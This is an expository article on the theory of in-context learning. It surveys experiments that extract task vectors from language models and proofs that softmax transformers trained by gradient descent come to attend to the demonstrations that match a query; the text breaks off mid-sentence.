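# Proofs that gradient descent forms task vectors in softmax and other nonlinear transformers

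## Task vectors and what a proof about training can show

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the prompt "Japan Tokyo France Paris China", which a capable model continues with "Beijing". The task isn't named in the prompt, so the model has to infer "capital of" from the two example pairs. Each pair, such as "Japan Tokyo", is called a demonstration, and the last input, "China", is called the query.

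In many language models, the demonstrations in a prompt produce a task vector, a direction in the internal activations that represents the task. When researchers copy this vector into a prompt that has no demonstrations, the model will often do the task anyway. Task vectors appear during training without anyone designing them, and since 2024 several groups have tried to prove why, for transformers small enough to analyse by hand.

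### From prompt to answer

A transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of $d$ numbers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, $d$ is 4,096. Each layer uses these vectors to compute updates, which it adds to them. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream.

Attention is the part of the network that moves information between positions. Write the prompt as vectors $T_1, \dots, T_L$, with the query last. In the 2025 model of Bu and colleagues, the attention layer computes

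$$h_0=\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\pi_l\,W_V T_l,\qquad \pi_l=\frac{\exp\big((W_K T_l)^\top W_Q T_L\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{L-1}\exp\big((W_K T_j)^\top W_Q T_L\big)}.$$

The key matrix $W_K$ and the query matrix $W_Q$ score every earlier token against the query. The softmax, the fraction on the right, turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The value matrix $W_V$ transforms each token, and the layer averages the results, weighted by these shares. If three tokens score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets 79% of the attention. If training raises its score to 4, its share rises to 96%. This growth in the relevant tokens' share is called attention concentration. Much of the older theory studies "linear attention", which makes the mathematics far easier by dropping the softmax and using the raw scores as weights.

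Two further steps produce the output. Layer normalization rescales a vector to a standard size, here simply by dividing it by its length, and the residual connection adds the query back:

$$h=\frac{h_0}{\|h_0\|}+T_L.$$

The model's answer is the vocabulary entry whose vector has the largest inner product with $h$. If attention has produced the direction for "capital of", then $h$ is that direction plus the vector for "China".

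Most transformers also have feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A common kind multiplies by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero (the ReLU function) and multiplies again. *Provably Transformers Harness Multi-Concept Word Semantics for Efficient In-Context Learning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) first calls its model "two-layer" and later "one-layer". *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "one-layer" for nearly the same design. Both labels mean one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer. The simpler 2025 model has no ReLU and keeps its output matrix fixed at the identity, so the trained value matrix performs the function that the paper attributes to the feed-forward part. GPT-J, by comparison, has 28 layers.

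### How training changes the weights

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so it is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. For a task with two labels, $+1$ and $-1$, let $z$ be the label times the model's output, so that a positive $z$ means a correct answer. Cross-entropy is then $\log(1+e^{-z})$, and the hinge loss is $\max(0,\,1-z)$. Once $z$ passes 1, the hinge loss is zero and the example no longer affects the weights. Under cross-entropy, every example continues to affect the weights, but its effect shrinks as $z$ grows. Li and colleagues use the hinge loss in their 2024 paper, and both papers by Bu and colleagues use cross-entropy. Users care about something closer to the 0-1 loss, the probability that the top-ranked answer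 is wrong. This loss is useless for training because it is flat almost everywhere, but a theorem can still bound it.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small steps,

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)}),$$

where $\theta$ is the full set of trained weights, $\eta$ the step size and $\nabla L$ the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step. The path that the weights take is the training dynamics. For a transformer the loss is non-convex: its surface can have several valleys and flat places, and no general theorem guarantees that going downhill ends at the lowest point.

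### Finding a task vector in a trained model

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model handles a prompt in two parts, one that works out the task from the demonstrations and one that applies it to the query. Their prompts had the form "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They replaced the real query with a dummy such as "Plum" and recorded the activation at the final arrow after a middle layer. This activation was the task vector, and using a dummy kept information about the real query out of it. They then ran the model on the real query and an arrow, without demonstrations, and replaced the arrow's activation at that layer with the task vector.

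Across 18 tasks and seven open models, this kept roughly 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. With neither the vector nor demonstrations, the models reached only 10–20% accuracy. For countries and capitals, GPT-J scored 19% with no demonstrations, 72% with the vector and 80% with demonstrations. Some results were much worse than the average. On English-to-Spanish translation, the smallest model, Pythia 2.8B, scored 26% with the vector and 76% with demonstrations. In a second test, Hendel and colleagues gave a model demonstrations of one task and injected the vector of another, and the model mostly performed the injected task. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

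In the same month, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. Then they shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the pairs no longer showed any task, replaced one head's output at a time with its average, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. In GPT-J, they kept the ten most effective of the 448 heads and called the sum of those heads' average outputs a function vector.

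Todd and colleagues added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. On six tasks without demonstrations, average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Hendel and colleagues overwrite the hidden state instead of adding to it, but the later proofs model addition. The effect fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added the vector in late layers. They take this as a sign that the vector triggers further nonlinear computation in the layers that follow. A one-layer model has no such layers, so it can capture only part of this process.

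Neither experiment explains how the vector forms, as Hendel and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers also have no single agreed definition of a task vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines it practically, saying that one has formed if injecting it gives nearly the accuracy of in-context learning and higher accuracy than the model has without demonstrations. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) call most extraction recipes "largely ad hoc" and define the vector mathematically, as the average activation for one task minus the average over all tasks, in the limit of a long prompt. They also built a synthetic language of hidden bracket strings for which the usual ways of extracting task vectors fail. In their 2025 proof, Bu and colleagues avoid the problem of definition by building a direction $a_k$ for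 each task into the data and asking whether the output of attention comes to point along it.

### Weight differences with the same name

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced "task vector" with an earlier meaning in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, where it is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning (further training on one task), $\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}$. Adding a multiple of $\tau$ to the weights makes the model better at the task, and subtracting it makes the model worse. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting $\tau$ from the original weights, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

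For a model like GPT-J, a weight-difference vector has about 6 billion entries and changes the model's behaviour on every prompt, while an activation vector has 4,096 entries and affects only the run it is inserted into. Hendel and colleagues knowingly borrowed the name "task vector" for the activation kind, and the literature has mixed the two ever since. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove when adding and subtracting weight differences works in a one-layer softmax transformer, yet they cite both Hendel and Todd as users of the approach. Hongkang Li is also the first author of the 2024 work on in-context learning, so the two papers are easy to confuse. From here on, "task vector" means only the activation kind.

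### Three kinds of claim

Proofs about what transformers do in context differ a good deal in strength. The differences are easiest to see on linear regression, where three groups of results concern almost the same network. Each prompt has its own hidden vector $w$. The model receives $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i=\langle w,x_i\rangle$ and must predict $\langle w,x_{\text{query}}\rangle$.

The weakest claim is that some weights could do the task. Start from the guess $w=0$ and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error over the demonstrations. The prediction becomes

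$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,\langle x_i,x_{\text{query}}\rangle .$$

This is exactly a linear attention layer, with $\langle x_i,x_{\text{query}}\rangle$ as the score and $y_i$ as the value, so some choice of weights makes a single pass through the layer perform a step of regression. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier results of this type by Akyürek, von Oswald and their colleagues. In these results, the mathematician picks the weights directly, without training.

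A stronger claim is that the best weights do the task this way. Ahn and colleagues proved that, for inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, a one-layer linear transformer reaches its lowest possible training loss when it implements the formula above with $1/(n+d+1)$ in place of $\eta/n$. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, reached the same conclusion for noisy data. These results don't establish that training finds the best weights.

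Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, closed that gap for linear attention by proving a third kind of claim, about what training does. They showed that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches a global minimum of the loss from a suitable random start, even though the loss is non-convex.

Proofs about task vectors also differ in how much they show about training. Yan and colleagues prove that if a layer's activations already have a certain task-vector geometry, two more transformer blocks can turn them into the statistically ideal prediction. They note that this theorem concerns what a network can express, not its training dynamics. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) come close to a claim about the best weights. In linear-attention models with a restricted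 form of weights, they find critical points (places where the gradient vanishes) at which the arrow tokens hold weighted sums of the demonstrations. They write that task vectors "naturally emerge from the optimization dynamics", but the theorem doesn't establish this, because a critical point can be a saddle that training passes by and the proof doesn't track how the weights change during training.

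The 2024 papers by Li and colleagues and by Bu and colleagues, and the 2025 paper by Bu and colleagues, all make the third kind of claim, and they keep the softmax. This kind of claim is harder to prove but can explain more, including why training fails. A network that is able to hold the right weights may still not reach them because of the data it trained on, as happens in one half of the 2025 result. Only the 2025 paper, though, starts the query and key matrices from random weights, which it draws from a Gaussian. Both 2024 papers start these matrices as multiples of the identity matrix (in Li's case, on the part that reads the inputs), which already favours matching a token with similar tokens.

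### Reading the theorems

The theorems use cosine similarity, $\cos\langle u,a\rangle=u^\top a/(\|u\|\,\|a\|)$, to measure how closely a vector $u$ points along a task direction $a$. It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. An equal mixture of two perpendicular vectors of the same length has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each.

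Most bounds hide their constants behind order symbols, which compare two quantities as something grows, such as the dimension or the number of tasks:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $a_n=O(b_n)$ | $a_n$ is eventually at most a constant times $b_n$ |
| $a_n=\Omega(b_n)$ | $a_n$ is eventually at least a positive constant times $b_n$ |
| $a_n=\Theta(b_n)$ | both hold, so the two grow at the same rate |
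| $a_n=o(b_n)$ | $a_n/b_n$ shrinks to zero |

The rates can matter a lot. Cutting the target error $\varepsilon$ from 10% to 0.1% may take 10,000 times as many examples for a method that needs $O(\varepsilon^{-2})$ examples, but only three times as many for one that needs $O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$. The hidden constants can matter too. A cosine of $\Theta(1)$ stays above some fixed positive number instead of tending to zero like a cosine of $o(1)$, but that number could be 0.9 or 0.05.

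Many of the statements also hold only "with probability at least $1-\delta$", because the starting weights and the training sample are random and an unlucky draw can break the argument. $\delta$ can be as small as desired, but a smaller $\delta$ makes the theorem's conditions stricter. In the 2025 paper, the required number of training sentences grows with $\log(1/\delta)$, so lowering $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.001 triples it.

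## Representing a task and its answers by vector addition

In the 2025 model of Bu and colleagues, adding a task vector for "capital of" to the vector for "China" gives roughly the vector for "Beijing". They took this idea from an experiment on GPT-2 in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). The experiment supports the idea for some tasks, with a fair amount of error, but not for others.

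### Moving a task vector to other queries

Merullo and colleagues tested six models, from a GPT-2 with 124 million weights to BLOOM with 176 billion. Each prompt contained one demonstration and a query, such as a question about the capital of France with its answer, then the same question about Poland. The three main tasks were naming the capitals of 248 countries and territories, putting 1,567 verbs into the past tense, and capitalising colour words ("brown" to "Brown").

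To see how the answer forms, they applied the model's output layer to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model stopped there. In one example from the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, the top word was "Poland" at layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. The feed-forward part of layer 19 caused the switch by adding a single vector to the residual stream. In most of the models, the top word was first the query word and then the answer, and this pattern was clearer in the larger models.

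That vector could have been specific to Warsaw. To test this, Merullo and colleagues took it from one prompt and inserted it into prompts with no hint of the task, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The repetition leads the model to predict "China", and a general "capital of" vector should change the prediction to "Beijing". They used GPT-2 medium and replaced the output of every feed-forward layer from 18 to 23 with the vector.

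| Task | Right answer ranked first | Vector had no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Capital letters | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

The vector often raised the right answer in the model's ranking, but not to first place. On average, the right capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd, and the right past tense from about 7th to 3rd for regular verbs. When the vector failed on capitals, the model usually kept predicting the country, and sometimes it named another city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 medium had only a weak link between some countries and their capitals, especially for countries that rarely appeared in its training text. Some of the failures may therefore reflect gaps in the model's knowledge rather than a problem with vector addition.

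When the researchers replaced the output of only one layer, though, the right answer rose in the ranking but didn't reach first place. They had to replace the outputs of six layers, which adds the vector six times, so "query plus task vector" is a simplification. The results also depend on the model. In GPT-J, the same procedure worked well for capitalizing words but only weakly for naming capital cities and forming the past tense, perhaps because the vector has to be added at different layers in that model.

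Merullo and colleagues also tried the vector on ordinary questions without a demonstration, and it raised GPT-2 medium's accuracy on capitals from 5.6% to 33.0%. Part of this gain comes from the format of the answer, because without a demonstration the model tends to start a full sentence ("The capital of Poland is Warsaw"), while it is scored on giving the city straight away.

The feed-forward layers matter mainly when the model has to recall an answer from its training. If the prompt already contains the answer, attention can copy it. Merullo and colleagues showed this by deleting 24 feed-forward layers from BLOOM. Accuracy on the colour task fell by 73 points, to 1%, when the model had to turn "brown" into "Brown", but by only 17 points when it could copy "brown" unchanged.

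The pattern appeared in only some of six further tasks. Three of these tasks don't pair inputs and answers one to one: naming the kind of animal, a person's nationality, and a country's official language. In those three, the query word never ranked first before the answer did. GPT-2 medium still got 73% of the nationalities and 71% of the languages right, so it must answer such questions in some other way. Among the one-to-one tasks, the pattern appeared for opposites such as "able" and "unable" and for third-person verbs, but only sometimes for plurals.

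The arithmetic suggests why a single task vector works poorly when inputs share an answer. If $x_1+a=y$ and $x_2+a=y$, then $x_1=x_2$, so exact addition can't send both Argentina and Mexico to "Spanish" unless the two countries have the same vector. A model can still answer correctly if each sum is closer to "Spanish" than to any other word.

### The comparison with Word2Vec

Word2Vec, a method from 2013, gives every word one fixed vector, learned from the text around it. Relations between words then show up as differences between vectors. In the standard example, which *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector closest to "queen". For capitals, the calculation is

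$$\text{Paris}-\text{France}+\text{Poland}\approx\text{Warsaw},$$

where "Paris − France" serves as the task vector. (Bu and colleagues print this example with the sign reversed, as "France − Paris".) Word2Vec analogies also tend to fail for relations that aren't one to one, such as country to language, and Merullo and colleagues point to this as a further likeness.

With Word2Vec, a person has to choose the example pair and do the subtraction, whereas GPT-2 computes the task vector from the prompt and adds it during an ordinary run. A Word2Vec vector also stays the same in every sentence, while a transformer's vector for a word changes with the context and encodes much more than the word's meaning. For "boat", a model may also need to encode that the word starts with "b", rhymes with "coat" and is in lower case, according to *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025). That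 paper reports that Word2Vec-style arithmetic works on a language model's activations only in the subspace that encodes meaning. The theory of Bu and colleagues assumes vectors that contain little besides meaning.

### Words as sums of task concepts and item features

Bu and colleagues assume $K$ tasks. Each task has a task concept $a_k$, a direction that stands for a relation such as "capital of", and an item feature $b_k$, which separates the items within the task. All these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Leaving out noise and extra meanings, a query and its answer are

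$$\text{query}=0.1\,a_k+y\,b_k,\qquad \text{answer}=a_k+y\,b_k,\qquad y=\pm1.$$

The query and its answer share an item feature with the same sign. They differ only in how much of the task concept they contain, so adding $a_k$ to the query nearly gives the answer. The amount of $a_k$ already in the query lets attention connect the query with its task. The theory requires this amount to be small compared with the item feature, and Bu and colleagues set it to 0.1 for simplicity.

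Each task therefore has only two items, whereas Merullo's task had 248 countries and territories. If $+b_k$ stands for China and $-b_k$ for Japan, France has to share its item feature with one of them.

The words in a prompt are messier than this, because most of them have several meanings. For the $l$-th pair in a prompt,

$$\text{word}_l=\sum_{k\in\mathcal X_l}\big(0.1\,a_k+y_{k,l}\,b_k\big)+\xi_l,\qquad \text{answer}_l=\sum_{k\in\mathcal Y_l}\big(a_k+y_{k,l}\,b_k\big)+\xi'_l.$$

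The set $\mathcal X_l$ contains the tasks that the word relates to, and $\mathcal Y_l$ contains those that the answer relates to. Both always include the task that the whole prompt shares. Every other task joins each set independently with probability $1/K$, so a word relates to just under one extra task on average. When $K$ is large, about 37% of words have no extra task. "Apple", for example, could relate to a colour task with the answer "Red" and to a species task with the answer "Fruit".

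The terms $\xi_l$ and $\xi'_l$ are Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ in each coordinate. They stand for the imprecision in how a model represents meaning. In Bu and colleagues' simulations, $d$ is 3,000 and $\sigma_p$ is 0.01. The noise vector is then about 0.55 long, more than half the length of $a_k$, but it is spread over so many directions that its component along any given one is typically only about 0.01.

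The correct answer to the query has no noise and only one meaning, $a_k+y\,b_k$ for the shared task. In an example from Bu and colleagues, the answer to "China" is "Panda" if the demonstrations pair countries with national symbols, and "Peony" if they pair them with national flowers. The word "China" may carry both meanings in either prompt.

To answer, the model compares its output with a fixed dictionary of $7K+K'$ tokens. Each task contributes seven:

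- the two answers, $a_k+b_k$ and $a_k-b_k$
- the two queries, $0.1a_k+b_k$ and $0.1a_k-b_k$
- the task concept $a_k$ alone
- the two item features alone, $b_k$ and $-b_k$

The other $K'$ tokens are common words such as "what" and "the", which are unrelated to any task and have directions of their own. Bu and colleagues scale every dictionary entry to length 1, because otherwise a longer vector would get a higher score simply for being long. Noise and words with several meanings appear only in the prompt, not in the dictionary.

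### Three kinds of prompt

Bu and colleagues define three distributions of text and train a separate model on each. They then test the models on prompts with demonstrations, either as bare pairs or as full questions.

| Distribution | Everyday example | Where the task appears |
|---|---|---|
| Word-label demonstrations | Japan Tokyo France Paris China | Only in what the pairs have in common |
| Question-answer sentences | What is the capital of Japan? Tokyo | In the word "capital" |
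| Question-answer demonstrations | What is the capital of Japan? Tokyo. What is the capital of France? Paris. What is the capital of China? | In the word "capital" and in what the pairs have in common |

A question-answer sentence consists of $M$ positions followed by the query and the answer. The task concept $a_k$ occupies one of the $M$ positions, chosen at random, and common words fill the rest. In "What is the capital of Japan? Tokyo", $M$ is 5 and "capital" is in the fourth position. A statement such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" also works, because the task word still comes before the query. The same vector $a_k$ thus represents both the word "capital" and the task of naming capitals. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the two differ somewhat in real models, since the vector that Merullo's team extracted for capitals doesn't exactly match GPT-2's representation of the word.

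Word-label prompts are harder because the model has to work out the task. After "Japan Sakura China" (sakura is the Japanese cherry blossom), it could reasonably give some probability to both "Panda" and "Peony". Bu and colleagues suggest measuring this difficulty as 1 divided by the probability of the model's top answer. A model scores 1 if it is certain and 2 if it is evenly split between two answers.

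The distributions also differ in the information available to attention before the query. In a question-answer sentence, the earlier words contain the task concept but no item features. In both kinds of demonstration prompt, every example pair contains item features, which can contaminate the task vector and push the model towards the wrong answer.

### The addition in numbers

Suppose that attention has done its job perfectly and its normalized output is exactly $a$, the vector for "capital of". Let the query be "China", with the vector $0.1a+b$, and let $-b$ stand for Japan. The residual connection adds the query to the task vector:

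$$h=a+(0.1a+b)=1.1a+b.$$

Each dictionary entry's score is its inner product with $h$. The entry for "Beijing" is $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, so its score is $(1.1+1)/\sqrt2\approx1.485$. The last column of the table gives the scores for the query alone.

| Entry, before scaling to length 1 | Example | Score with task vector | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | Beijing | 1.485 | 0.778 |
| $0.1a+b$ | China | 1.104 | 1.005 |
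| $a$ | capital | 1.100 | 0.100 |
| $b$ | item feature alone | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| $a-b$ | Tokyo | 0.071 | −0.636 |
| $0.1a-b$ | Japan | −0.886 | −0.985 |
| $-b$ | opposite item feature | −1.000 | −1.000 |

All entries for other tasks and all common words score 0. Without the task vector, the top answer is "China" itself, which is also what GPT-2 medium usually predicted when Merullo's vector failed. Adding the task vector puts "Beijing" ahead by 0.38. Noise of the size used in the simulations changes each score by about 0.01, far too little to reverse the order.

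The task vector's length can vary within a range without changing the answer. If attention contributed $s\,a$ instead of $a$, "Beijing" would come first for any $s$ between about 0.37 and 2.31. Below that range the model repeats "China", and above it the model answers "capital". Layer normalization sets the length to 1, well inside the range.

The addition also works for a word with two meanings. Let $a_1$ stand for national symbols and $a_2$ for national flowers, and let "China" be $0.1a_1+b_1+0.1a_2+b_2$. Adding $a_1$ gives "Panda" a score of 1.485 and "Peony" 0.778, and adding $a_2$ instead swaps the scores. A single query vector can therefore lead to different answers, depending on the task the model takes from the demonstrations.

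The model can rank an answer first by a clear margin and still give it a low probability. The simulations use two tasks and 100 common words, which makes 114 dictionary entries. In the first example, "Beijing" ranks first, but the softmax over these entries gives it a probability of only about 3.6%. The cross-entropy loss is therefore about 3.3, although the 0-1 loss is zero. Layer normalization fixes the length of the task vector, so further training can't raise the probability much by lengthening the vector.

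### Evidence for the geometry

Bu and colleagues give two reasons for building their data this way. One is their own experiment with GPT-2 medium, in which they used Merullo's method to extract task vectors for two tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the origin of a symbolic creature. They then plotted the layer-22 vectors for queries and answers in two and three dimensions, with one axis along the task vector. The queries had a small component along this axis, the answers had a larger one, and adding the task vector to a query brought it close to its answer.

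This matches the formulas $0.1a_k+y\,b_k$ and $a_k+y\,b_k$, but it's weak evidence. The plot covers only two tasks in one model, and Bu and colleagues report no statistic for how well the vectors fit. It also can't show that item features are perpendicular to the task vector, because the other axes are perpendicular to it by construction. The plot does show that a query and its answer lie close together along those other axes.

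Their other reason comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, who define the vector for a concept by what it does when added to a model's final activation. Adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between, say, a mammal word and a bird word. The logarithm of those odds changes by the inner product of the added vector with the difference between the two words' output vectors. That inner product must therefore be zero. From requirements of this kind, Park and colleagues prove that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal":

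$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\perp \ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}.$$

The vector for "mammal" is then the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector, just as an answer in the model of Bu and colleagues is a task concept plus a perpendicular item feature. The proof assumes that such concept vectors exist, so Park and colleagues looked for them in two open models, Gemma and LLaMA-3. They took more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts words into categories and subcategories, and estimated a vector for each from the output vectors of its words. To check these estimates, they set aside 30% of each concept's words and found that these had about the predicted component along the concept's vector, while random words had almost none.

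They also calculated how adding a vector would change the model's predictions. Moving from "plant" towards "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by an average of 5.1. The average change in the log-odds between mammals and reptiles was only −0.06, as the theory predicts, but its standard deviation was 1.2, so many individual word pairs shifted noticeably in one direction or the other.

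Park and colleagues measured the angle in the formula above across WordNet's nouns and found that its cosine was close to 0. It was far from 0 when they replaced the parent concept with a random one. The result could also have come from the word lists, since every mammal word is also on the animal list, so they drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept to stop the lists from nesting. The cosine stayed near 0 with the model's original word vectors but not with shuffled ones. They conclude that the geometry reflects meaning, although *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such orthogonality is trivial in high-dimensional spaces.

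Bu and colleagues base their perpendicular task concepts partly on an earlier result that Park and colleagues summarize. In that result, concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, have perpendicular vectors. This holds for a particular inner product, which Park and colleagues estimate by rescaling the output vectors so that no direction dominates. The rescaling works only for the final layer, and they leave open the geometry of the inner layers, where researchers find task vectors.

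Park and colleagues studied categories, while in-context learning often involves relations between words. Tokyo belongs to the category of capitals, so their result fits the formula for an answer, $a_k+y\,b_k$. They didn't test whether "Japan" and "Tokyo" have the same item feature, which the addition also requires. Word2Vec analogies, Merullo's experiment and the GPT-2 plot support that assumption.

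## How attention comes to select the demonstrations that match the query

Adding a task vector to a query works only if attention has picked out the right parts of the prompt. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent can train a transformer to make this selection in a simple classification task, where some demonstrations show the answer to the query and others are noise. To their knowledge, this was the first analysis of training for in-context learning that kept both the softmax and the ReLU layer.

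Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, had already analysed softmax attention without a ReLU layer, on linear regression whose inputs come from a fixed set of perpendicular features. They proved that during training, attention first moves to the demonstrations with the query's feature, and that the squared error then falls almost to its minimum.

### Tasks that depend on two patterns

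In the data of Li and colleagues, every input is a relevant pattern plus a smaller amount of an irrelevant one:

$$x=\mu_j+\kappa\,\nu_k .$$

There are $M_1$ relevant patterns $\mu_j$ and $M_2$ irrelevant patterns $\nu_k$, all perpendicular to one another and of the same length $\beta$, a constant of at least 1. In photographs, for example, the relevant patterns could be animals and the irrelevant ones backgrounds. The factor $\kappa$ is random and lies between $-1/2$ and $1/2$.

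Each task labels one relevant pattern $+1$ and another $-1$. Inputs with any other relevant pattern get a random label. For example, one task might label cats $+1$, dogs $-1$ and horses at random, while another labels dogs $+1$ and horses $-1$. With $M_1$ relevant patterns, there are $M_1(M_1-1)$ such tasks. The same pattern can have different labels in different tasks, so the network has to get the label from the demonstrations.

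The prompt is a matrix with one column per demonstration and a last column for the query:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}x_1&x_2&\cdots&x_l&x_{\text{query}}\\ y_1&y_2&\cdots&y_l&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column $p_i$ holds an input and its label, so attention to a demonstration retrieves both. The label part $y_i$ is a fixed vector $q$ for the label $+1$ and $-q$ for $-1$.

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much of a training prompt is useful. Each of the two deciding patterns appears in a demonstration with probability $\alpha/2$, and the other patterns share the remaining $1-\alpha$. Under Li and colleagues' construction, the fraction of demonstrations that share the query's pattern is therefore $\alpha/2$, although they describe it as $\alpha$.

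The network averages the columns with softmax attention shares $\pi_s$ and passes the result through $m$ ReLU neurons:

$$F(P)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(w_i^\top\sum_{s=1}^{l}\pi_s W_V p_s\Big).$$

The sign of $F$ is the predicted label. Each $c_i$ is set at random to $1/m$ or $-1/m$ and then fixed, so roughly half of the neurons push $F$ toward each label. Stochastic gradient descent on the hinge loss trains the other parameters, which are the query, key and value matrices and the neuron weights $w_i$.

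### What the theorem requires

The main theorem gives conditions under which, with high probability, the trained network has an average hinge loss of at most $O(\varepsilon)$ over all $M_1(M_1-1)$ tasks, including those it never trained on. This bound can only apply to queries that contain one of the two deciding patterns, because the labels of other queries are random.

| Quantity | Condition |
|---|---|
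| Training tasks | Every relevant pattern has each label in equally many tasks, and in at least one |
| Neurons | $m\ge\Omega(M_1^2\log M_1)$ |
| Demonstrations per training prompt | At least $\Omega(\log M_1/\alpha)$ and $\Omega(1/(\beta^2\alpha))$ |
| Demonstrations per test prompt | At least $1/\alpha'$, where $\alpha'$ plays the role of $\alpha$ at test time |
| Prompts per batch | $B\ge\Omega(\max\{\varepsilon^{-2},M_1\}\log M_1)$ |
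| Training steps | $T=\Theta(\eta^{-1}M_1\,\alpha^{-2/3}\beta^{-2/3}\sqrt{\log M_1})$ |
| Training prompts in total | $N=BT$ |

If $\alpha$ falls by half, training prompts must be twice as long, and the network needs about 1.6 times as many steps and training prompts. Tripling the pattern strength $\beta$ cuts the number of steps roughly in half, but the theorem treats $\beta$ as a constant, so it doesn't cover patterns whose strength grows with the size of the problem. The target error $\varepsilon$ affects only the batch size. With up to 100 relevant patterns, cutting $\varepsilon$ from 10% to 1% takes 100 times as many prompts.

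The stated prompt length may be too short, because one step of the proof assumes that the number of demonstrations is at least of order $\max\{M_1,M_2\}\log M_1$. When there are many patterns, this is far more than $\log M_1/\alpha$.

The condition on tasks is easy to meet. Training on pattern 1 against 2, 2 against 3, and so on until $M_1$ against 1 gives every pattern the label $+1$ once and $-1$ once. These $M_1$ tasks are a fraction $1/(M_1-1)$ of all tasks (Li and colleagues print an exponent of $-1/2$ here, which doesn't match their own counts). That is 6 of 30 tasks with six patterns, and 100 of 9,900 with 100 patterns. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the error on the remaining tasks was large with fewer than $M_1$ training tasks and close to zero with $M_1$ or more, provided the training tasks covered every pattern with both labels.

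### Why matching demonstrations gain attention

The ReLU complicates the gradient analysis because a neuron with a negative input outputs zero and receives no gradient. Li and colleagues handle this using "lucky neurons", whose random initial weights make them respond to the right kind of prompt. They prove that a constant fraction of the neurons are lucky and that these stay active throughout training. An active ReLU neuron outputs its input unchanged, so the network's output depends on attention in a simple way.

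Let $v_s$ measure how far demonstration $s$ pushes the output towards the correct label, and let $\bar v=\sum_r\pi_r v_r$ be the average push under the current attention. If the score of demonstration $s$ rises slightly, the average changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \bar v}{\partial\,\text{score}_s}=\pi_s\,(v_s-\bar v).$$

Gradient descent therefore raises the scores of demonstrations that push the output toward the correct label more than average, and lowers the others. Demonstrations with the query's pattern always have the query's correct label, so their scores rise. Those with the other deciding pattern always have the wrong label, so their scores fall. The remaining demonstrations have random labels, and their effects largely cancel over a batch. The effects of irrelevant patterns also largely cancel, because these patterns occur equally often with both labels.

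These changes are stored in $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which all prompts share. When the query contains $\mu_j$, the update to $W_Q$ mainly strengthens the component along $\mu_j$. Growth is smaller by a factor of about $M_2$ along an irrelevant pattern, and by a factor of about $M_1$ along a relevant pattern that never shares a training task with $\mu_j$. $W_K$ changes in the same way. An attention score is the product of a query part and a key part, so it grows with the square of the accumulated change.

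The growth per step is at least proportional to

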